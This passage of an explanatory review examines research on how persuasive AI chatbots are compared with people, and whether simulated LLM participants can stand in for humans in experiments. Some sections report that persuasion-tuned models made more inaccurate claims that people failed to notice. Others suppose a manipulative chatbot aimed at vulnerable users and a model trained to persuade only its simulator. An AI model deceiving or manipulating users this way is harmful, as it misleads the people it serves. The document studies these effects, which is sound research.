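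The task may matter too. In the debates, GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for a particular person may have been important. In a longer chat, an AI can try many arguments, and people reveal what concerns them as they talk. Personal data would then add less, but none of the three studies tested this explanation.

Later evidence suggests that basic personal information makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive. The evidence for the large effect originally claimed is now weak.

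### How the debate result spread

Other people often overstated the debate study's result. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reported that models such as GPT-4, when they had personal information, were more persuasive than humans "64% of the time". The paper's figure applies only to pairs in which one side was more persuasive than the other. It can be calculated from the journal version's odds figure, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If a third of the pairs were tied, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 43% of all pairs and the human in 24%.

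*Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, an article about using GPT-4 to imitate different ways of talking to patients, apparently describes the same experiment. It states that GPT-4 increased the likelihood of someone changing their mind by 87% compared with a human who had the same personal information. The preprint reported an 81.7% increase in the odds, not the likelihood, and the human opponents in that comparison had no personal information. In the example above, odds 81.7% higher raised the likelihood from 40% to 55%, an increase of only about 37%.

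Dolan (2025) covered the journal article for the news site PsyPost under the headline *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*. The headline goes far beyond the experiment, in which the humans were crowdworkers with no known skill in persuasion, and some of them had to argue against their own views. Reason used a more careful headline, *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, but wrote that the results "confirm AI's power of persuasion". In a reaction published by Science Media Centre España, an expert called the study "extremely relevant" but asked for tests with other companies' models.

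Many people who read these accounts will never see the correction. It does not affect the comparisons with humans that most of the accounts quoted, but it undermines the idea that personal information made GPT-4 persuasive.

### AI against human persuaders

A meta-analysis combines the estimates from several studies into a weighted average. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) looked for experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders. By May 2025, they had found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. They left out four others because they could not get the necessary data.

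On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On the traffic study's scale, that is half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3. Hölbling and colleagues found insufficient evidence of an overall difference.

This average is less informative than the large number of participants makes it look. The studies ranged from GPT-3 writing short messages in favour of vaccination to Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussing politics. According to the meta-analysis, about 76% of the variation between the estimates came from real differences between studies rather than chance. An average near zero can therefore combine settings where AI did better with settings where humans did.

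Hölbling and colleagues tried to work out which settings favoured AI with a statistical model that included the subject, the type of AI and whether there was a conversation. The model explained 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimated six numbers from only 12 results. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models in otherwise similar settings, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that the model may have fitted chance patterns.

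They also used Egger's test to look for signs that studies with unimpressive results were missing. The test checks whether studies with larger standard errors report larger effects. If all results are available, small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the same average as large ones. If only significant positive results are available, a study with a standard error of 3.5 points must show an effect of at least 6.9 points, while one with a standard error of 0.5 needs only 1 point, so reported effects grow with the standard error. The test gave a p-value of 0.018, meaning a pattern this strong would be unusual if effects were unrelated to study size.

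The trim-and-fill method assumes that a complete set of results would be symmetrical around its average. It temporarily removes extreme estimates from one side until the rest are symmetrical and recalculates the average. Then it puts the removed estimates back and adds an invented mirror image of each to represent the missing studies. Here it added no studies, which Hölbling and colleagues took as a sign that the risk of publication bias was low.

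That conclusion is too reassuring. The small debate study with personalised GPT-4 found an unusually large effect. Hölbling and colleagues thought personalisation probably explained it, but since the correction there is less reason to think so. Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects, which would produce the same pattern. A real difference between small and large studies would too, for example if the smaller ones were more likely to use live conversations. With only 12 varied estimates, neither test can separate these explanations.

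The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues asked a narrower question with much more data: can current AI systems out-persuade skilled humans in typed conversations? It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. In the experiments on opinions, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 argued for one of ten British policies, as did several groups of people:

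| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen crowdworkers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

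The study included only 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. Persuaders within the other groups differed little in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If canvassers vary as little, replacing these 19 with another 19 would typically change their average by only a fraction of a point. A larger concern is that they all came from one firm, whose training or clients may be unusual.

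The AI also outperformed canvassers when money was at stake. In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years.

The AI seems to have won largely because it could write so much so quickly. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

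This may help explain why GPT-4 without personal information did not clearly beat humans in the 2024 debates. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, and its human opponents wrote more, so the experiment may have removed an AI's main advantage over a person. GPT-4 was also an older model, which may be another reason for the result.

The finding of no overall difference still holds for the studies in the meta-analysis, where most estimates came from single written messages, but the newer evidence has overturned it for leading models in unrestricted text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, or persuaders whom people already knew and trusted. They also prevented people from pasting prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed the human persuaders.

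### Conversations and single messages

Argyle and colleagues also found that a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 persuaded people no better than a single generic message. They had predicted that motivational interviewing, in which the AI helps people find their own reasons to change their minds, would work best, but it often did worst. They suggested that a generic message is an easier way to persuade people than a conversation.

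Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than written messages. They write that this contrasts sharply with recent smaller studies.

Part of the disagreement may come from statistical power. The messages in Argyle and colleagues' experiments moved attitudes by about 3 points. If conversations were 41% more persuasive, they would add about 1.2 points, which is less than those experiments could reliably detect. The conversations in those experiments also lasted a few minutes at most, compared with an average of nine minutes in the larger study. The general claim that conversation adds nothing now looks wrong, but it may still be true of very short conversations.

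### Facts, false claims and deception

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, but the correlation was based on only eight prompting strategies. The 2026 study provides better evidence for this link. Making the AI write at human length and speed cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and lowered the persuasion effect by 4.2 points. The researchers assigned this restriction at random, so it caused the drop. But it also made people wait for replies and gave them less to read, so the missing claims may not account for the whole loss.

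Humans were also more persuasive when they made more claims, so later work has upheld the early finding. Researchers still don't know why more claims persuade. People may respond to each additional fact, they may be more likely to come across the one argument that convinces them, or they may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Another 2025 result suggested that AI might persuade people by deceiving them. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instructions lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

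However, a model that makes many claims may make more mistakes even if those mistakes are not what persuades people. In the 2025 data, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of conversations. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The researchers suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not the claims are true, but 13 groups are too few to establish this from the two percentages. If we treat the groups as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 67% to 97% for all claims and 36% to 92% for accurate ones, so the two counts could easily be equally good predictors.

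The evidence that people failed to notice false claims is stronger, because it comes from thousands of conversations. After each one, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy explained about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

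People may still be able to spot false claims despite this result. Participants gave one rating for a whole conversation, had no particular reason to check anything, and may have caught individual errors without concluding that their partner was lying. An automated system checked the facts, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation. The AI was instructed to persuade, so the study cannot show how often an ordinary assistant misleads its users.

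Researchers have not established whether false claims make an AI more persuasive about ordinary political issues. False claims probably do help it promote conspiracy theories, as the accuracy rule in Costello and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### Lasting opinion change

The early finding that a single conversation with an AI can change opinions for longer than the experiment lasts has held up fairly well. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* cited a trial in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories, and reported that the effects lasted even among the most committed believers. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than a third of the effect on political opinions remained after a month. Before 2026, the longest follow-up that Hackenburg and colleagues cite for this kind of study was two months.

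In September 2026, the researchers again contacted the participants in their newer experiments. About 69% of the people in the three experiments on opinions responded, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards (points) | Effect after 5 to 10 months (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

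About 14% of the AI's effect remained months later, with a wide interval of 3% to 26%. People who were only being polite to the researchers, or answering carelessly, would be unlikely to show a difference by then. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than their main results.

The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it fell to 40% of its original size after one month and kept shrinking at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months. The measurements come from two studies that used different models, so this comparison is rough.

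The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but an effect of up to 1.9 points could have remained, which is as large as the estimate for AI. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. This could be because its effect was larger to begin with, so the data do not show that changes in opinion fade more slowly when an AI causes them than when a person does.

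The AI's advantage in raising money lasted less well. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more. The original difference was 14.7 pence.

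## Whether simulated participants can make up for small samples

Simulated participants never get tired or drop out, and they cost very little. Comparing ten versions of the persuasive chat with 1,089 people each would mean recruiting nearly 11,000 people and paying them about $27,000. If a language model played the participants, the same conversations might take a night and cost about $2,200, assuming the persuader and the participant each cost 10 cents per conversation. One study reported spending $2,125 on exploratory research with AI that would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people, according to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives*.

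Speed may matter more than money, since newer models often replace the ones in a human study before the study is published. A team with a working simulation could rerun it on the day of each new release, and the same simulated people could talk to every model. Simulation also puts nobody at risk, so researchers could use it to study how depressed teenagers might respond to a manipulative chatbot. An imperfect simulation might therefore be better than no study, or than a study of 20 people.

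How far this argument holds depends on what researchers do with the simulated answers.

### Piloting, replacement and combination

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish three uses of simulation, which need very different assumptions:

| Use | What the team does | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piloting | Simulates many versions of a study and tests the most promising with people | The simulation picks good versions more often than chance would |
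| Replacement | Reports the simulated effect as an estimate of the effect on people | The simulator's errors are the same on average in the treatment and control groups |
| Combination | Adds simulated answers to a human sample and uses the human answers to correct them | The real and simulated people represent the same population, and the model has not learned from these people's answers |

Piloting is the least risky use of simulated participants, because researchers still test the selected versions with people. Stanford University (2025) lists pilot studies among the uses of simulation, along with testing assumptions and estimating sample sizes. But a simulated pilot can still waste money if it leads researchers to test the wrong versions. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues describe, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects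 from 156 published studies. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for persuasive prompts, of which 10 work, and its simulator recommends about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. About one in ten of the recommended prompts would work, the same share as among the original 100.

Choosing the prompts with the largest simulated effects should work better than choosing by significance, because a large simulated sample makes almost any difference significant. Hullman and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between simulated and human effects in two large sets of studies, although the simulated effects were too large on average. In another project, the simulation got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.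 A pilot of this kind might identify a prompt that adds 10 points, but probably not one that adds 1. QUT, an Australian university, describes a study in which combining language models' predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

Simulation may be less useful for finding confusing wording. One participant in the invented traffic study thought "charge" meant a fine. A language model is unlikely to make that mistake, so five real people might reveal more about the wording than 5,000 simulated ones.

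Replacing human participants with simulated ones requires a much stronger assumption, which can fail even when the simulator predicts individual answers accurately. Suppose 30% of people accept an assistant's wrong answer, with or without a warning label. A simulator predicts every choice correctly in the group without the label. In the group with the label, it wrongly predicts that 10% of people will reject the answer when they would accept it. If the groups are the same size, the simulator is right about 95% of people overall, but its predictions show the label lowering overreliance from 30% to 20% when the label has no effect.

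Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration of the same problem, in which a model predicted yes-or-no labels with 90% accuracy. Using its predictions in place of the real labels biased the estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers can rule out this kind of error only if they already know how people respond in each group, in which case they would not need the simulation.

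### What a million simulated answers measure

Suppose the persuasive chat moves people by 6 points but simulated participants by 9. With 500,000 simulated participants per group and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25 × √(2/500,000), or 0.05 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9 to 9.1. This is a precise estimate of the simulator's response, but it is 3 points higher than the effect on people.

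More simulated answers can't reduce this error, because they all come from the same model. A human study with 139 people per group would have a standard error of 3 points, so a million simulated answers are about as accurate here as answers from 278 people. Simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones, which makes the interval even narrower.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents a larger, simulated sample as a way to increase statistical power. In its example, where the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, replacing 100 people with 1,000 simulated answers raises power from about 52% to over 99.9%. The calculation is correct if the simulator responds exactly as people do. If the true effect in people is zero and the simulator's bias is 0.2 standard deviations, the same calculation gives a 99.9% chance of a false positive.

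### When the treatment changes the simulated person

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the treatment in a simulated experiment can change what a participant was like beforehand. For example, a chat about traffic could change whether the participant already owned a car, which can't happen in a real experiment. A prompt usually describes a participant with a few facts, such as "a 30-year-old man", and the language model infers the rest from the text it is given, which includes the treatment.

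In their example, the simulated man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may answer as a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and as someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. If the man is happier with the second coach, that coach may have given better advice, or the model may have simulated someone easier to please.

Language models learn mostly from records of what people chose to do. In those records, athletes have more technical conversations about exercise than other people do, so a technical conversation is evidence that the speaker is an athlete. An experiment breaks this link by assigning conversations at random, but the model still infers the person from the conversation. Lin and colleagues therefore say researchers should treat simulated experiments as observational studies, which compare people who were already different:

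simulated difference = effect of the treatment + difference between the simulated people

In the traffic study, suppose cyclists rate the charge at 70 and drivers at 40 before any persuasion. After the cooking chat, the model answers as a cyclist half the time, so the average rating is 55. After the persuasive chat, it answers as a cyclist 60% of the time, which raises the average to 58 even if the arguments persuaded nobody. That 3-point difference alone would turn a true effect of 6 points into a simulated effect of 9.

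Lin and colleagues tested for this problem by asking simulated users about things the treatment should not affect, such as their race, citizenship and political party. If the answers differ between treatments, the model is simulating different people under each one. In most tests, the researchers gave a model the age and sex of 100 people and simulated each person 30 times under both treatments. One experiment put a leading statement before a survey question. In two others, an assistant spoke well or badly of a book or a film.

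The answers differed substantially between treatments across the models and settings, although two of the smaller, older models showed very little difference in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that those two showed less difference because weaker models infer less from the conversation. If so, better models could make the problem worse.

More detailed descriptions often helped, especially when they included answers to questions closely related to the topic. But for several models in the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status initially made the two groups less alike. For one model, the added details made little difference in the conversations. The simulated treatment effects also changed as the descriptions became more detailed, then stabilized, which suggests that the original estimates were biased. The final estimates may still be wrong, since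 the experiments did not measure how real people responded to the same treatments. A real person might also describe their politics a little differently after reading a leading statement, but their race would not change.

### How simulated people compare with real ones

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with real and simulated people. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had given feedback on AI models two years earlier. In each of four rounds, participants talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. Two of the models were trained further on people's earlier feedback, one had a prompt describing the participant, and one was an ordinary version of Llama.

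GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and how AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

| | Reading real conversations | Holding its own conversations | People's own consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
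| Correlation with people's overall preferences | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Agreement with the individual's ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o and the participant agreed on about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The last column compares people's rankings with the scores they gave the same models in the same round. People were not fully consistent between the two, so nobody could predict their rankings perfectly.

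The simulation therefore predicted overall preferences among the models well but individual people's preferences poorly. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 compare only four models, so they are less impressive than they look. When given the real conversations, GPT-4o also reversed the order of the top two models, which people had rated almost equally.

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it gave the top spot to the first model listed 44.9% of the time and to the last only 7.2% of the time. People did so 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking. In a pilot that always listed the models in the same order, the bias could have decided the result.

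When GPT-4o played the user, it preferred familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people also brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. Its messages were also more polished and more flattering to the assistant. Flattery from real people tended to make the assistant's next reply more flattering, but flattery from GPT-4o had the opposite effect. A simulation could therefore miss a harm that builds up as the user and the assistant encourage each other. Simulated users were also much more alike than real ones, especially when they discussed their emotional wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues point out that their method was simple and common, and that newer simulators may do better.

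### Changing beliefs and pushing back

Persuasion is harder to simulate than a preference, because the simulated opinions have to change at the right moments. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after each message from the persuader, then divided 84 people into two groups by the pattern of their answers. Opinions barely moved in one group of 44, while those of the other 40 people moved a lot early on and then drifted partly back. The statistical method always produces as many groups as researchers specify, so these may not be two distinct kinds of people, but averaging everyone's answers together would hide the difference between the two patterns.

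They then compared an ordinary prompted language model with a simulator that explicitly tracks beliefs. This simulator splits each message into separate claims and adjusts the probabilities of several connected beliefs before writing a reply. GPT-5.4 rated how human 50 conversations of each kind seemed, from 0 to 100. The belief-tracking simulator scored 81.3, real people 80.0 and the ordinary model 64.7. Giving the ordinary model a description of the connected beliefs did not raise its score (64.2).

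This is good evidence that the belief-tracking simulator looks more human to a language model, but it doesn't show that the simulator is persuaded by the same arguments as people are. The choice of simulator also changed which leading models seemed most persuasive. When both simulators faced what Moore and colleagues call a naive persuader, the ordinary model moved about 8 points towards the persuader's position and the belief-tracking one moved about 7 points away from it. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether its assistant persuades people, depending on which simulator it used.

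Simulated users in studies of overreliance also have to object to the assistant as often as real users do, and for similar reasons. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The study had a language model read each conversation up to that point and write the user's next message. Another model judged whether the real and simulated users pushed back, for example by disputing the assistant's reply.

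| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 of the conversations, so their figures are less precise. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back equally often whether the assistant disagreed or agreed. Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement much as people do, but pushed back far too often in both cases. A simulator can therefore be right about how much disagreement changes the rate of pushback and wrong about the overall rate, or the reverse.

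Luna seems to have reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that the judge considered false, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, often correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. Real users pushed back 12% of the time. A study of overreliance that used Luna could greatly overestimate how well people catch mistakes. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies did not make it respond to disagreement as they do.

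These results are weaker because the challenges and endorsements were not randomly assigned, the analysis of correctness was not planned, and the main judge came from the same family as Luna. After a challenge, Luna often wrote that the assistant had misunderstood it. If all of those messages count as pushback, Luna and real users no longer differ in how they react to disagreement, but Luna's tendency to dispute mistakes remains under every definition of pushback Huang tried.

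### Differences between groups of people

A simulator can be roughly right for one group and badly wrong for another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries ask a shopping assistant run by GPT-4o to do things like change an order or return a purchase. Each person tried four of 18 tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. The researchers set the levels by having GPT-4o play the customer as well and counting how often the assistant succeeded in five attempts at each task.

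The assistant completed 45.2% of the tasks with American participants. On the hardest tasks, it had failed every time with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, since an assistant that succeeds a fifth of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with real ones 39.0% of the time.

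The last column of the next table shows the average absolute difference between the real and simulated success rates across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Success with people | Average gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
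| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The assistant did significantly worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences in success between countries were not significant. With only about 40 people in most groups, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of about 5 points by chance, so small differences in the last column mean little.

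Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated customers, who had no particular dialect or nationality. Their results show that one standard simulated user can't represent everyone, but not whether a simulator designed to imitate each group would do better. Such a simulator could exaggerate stereotypes. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which language models playing members of a group sounded more like outsiders' ideas of the group than like its members.

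### Combining human and simulated answers

Researchers can correct for the simulator's bias by measuring it on real people. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines a small set of real answers with a large set of predictions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to older methods in survey statistics. In *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025), Broska, Howes and van Loon adapted the method for experiments with human and simulated participants.

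Suppose 100 people give the traffic charge an average rating of 58. The simulator predicts an average of 64 for the same 100 people and 62 for 10,000 others from the same population. It rates both groups too highly, but the difference between its two averages suggests that the 100 people happen to be slightly more favourable than the population. The team therefore lowers the human average a little:

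estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for the others − simulated average for the same people)

The weight λ determines how much the simulator's ratings affect the estimate. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 58 + 0.5 × (62 − 64) = 57. A simulator that rated everyone 20 points higher would give the same estimate, because the extra 20 points would appear in both averages and cancel out.

Let n be the number of people and N the number of additional simulated answers. SD is the standard deviation of the human answers, S that of the simulated ones, and ρ the correlation between the real and simulated answers of the same people. The variance of the estimate is:

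variance = SD²/n + λ²S² × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λρ × SD × S/n

The middle term is the noise that the simulated averages add, and the last is the noise they remove by predicting the human answers. The weight that makes the total smallest is λ = ρ × (SD/S) × N/(n + N). Putting it into the formula gives:

variance = (SD²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

With 100 people, the sample is then worth:

| ρ | With 1,000 simulated answers | With unlimited simulated answers |
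| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 people | 100 people |
| 0.3 | 109 people | 110 people |
| 0.5 | 129 people | 133 people |
| 0.8 | 239 people | 278 people |

If simulated and human answers correlate at 0.3, going from a thousand simulated answers to a million adds about as much precision as recruiting one more person. To gain more, the team needs a better simulator or more human participants.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, with plenty of predictions, the required human sample falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the human answers. To estimate a persuasion effect, researchers correct the average in each group separately and subtract one from the other. The reduction in sample size is the same as they would get by adjusting for a first rating that predicts the human answers equally well.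 The human answers also correct any error caused by the treatment changing the simulated person.

Measured gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated answers to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.35. Another project used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%, which implies almost the same correlation.

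The method needs a simulator that can predict which individuals will give high or low answers. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o reproduced overall preferences well but was poor at predicting individual ones. A simulator can therefore match human averages and still add little to a human sample. Better models should raise ρ, but people's own inconsistency limits how high it can go.

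Simulation may also add little to what the team already knows. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating already lowers the required sample from 1,089 people per group to 392. A simulator that used the first rating and everything else about the person might produce predictions that correlate with the second rating at 0.82, which would lower the required sample only to about 357 per group.

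A 13% gain would save about 250 of the 2,178 people needed for an unadjusted study of a 3-point effect. That is about $950 in pay and fees, which might not cover the extra work. The saving could be much larger in a study of lawyers or doctors, if the simulator can predict how they perform. The method does not correct selection bias. If the human sample contains only experienced AI users, the correction makes the simulated answers match experienced users too. Hullman and colleagues also warn that a small human sample may give a poor estimate of the simulator's errors, and that a sample large enough to estimate them well may already answer the research question without simulation.

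### Rechecking a simulator

Changing the language model behind a simulator can change the result, so a simulator that worked last year may not work now. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the success rate of the same shopping assistant rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. Anyone who compared two assistants using different simulated customers could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the assistant.

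People also change. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Kirk and colleagues' participants who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. A simulator that imitated these people well in 2023 might wrongly predict how easily an assistant could mislead them in 2025. But 92% of participants said that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences when they were shown it again.

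A correction based on an old persuasive model may also fail for a new one, because the new model's arguments may work differently on people and on the simulator. Suppose the old model moved people by 6 points and simulated participants by 9, and the new one moves simulated participants by 12. Subtracting the old error of 3 points suggests an effect of 9 on people. But if the new model uses arguments that work only on the simulator, the effect on people may still be 6. Such arguments are more likely if the company trained the model by rewarding it for persuading the same simulator.

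Checking for such an error requires a large human sample. When simulated answers are unlimited, almost all the uncertainty about the simulator's error comes from the human data. Detecting an error of 3 points with 80% power therefore takes 1,089 people per group, the same number needed to detect a 3-point effect on people directly. A team that needs one precise number would have to recruit just as many people if it simulated the result first.

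Simulation can save money when one check against human results covers many simulated comparisons. A team could test 50 prompts on simulated participants, then test five of them on people and see whether the simulator ranked those five correctly. The five should include some that did badly in the simulation, since testing only the top-ranked prompts can't show whether the simulator ranked good prompts too low. A successful check would support using the simulator to rank similar prompts for the same assistant, at least until the assistant or its users change.

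Researchers can't easily make such a check for the people simulation is supposed to protect. For example, they can't ethically expose depressed teenagers to a manipulative chatbot to find out whether a simulation of those conversations is accurate. They could instead compare the simulation with records of ordinary conversations, or with a trial that gives some existing users a safer chatbot. Even if the simulated conversations were realistic, they would be weak evidence of how much harm the chatbot does.
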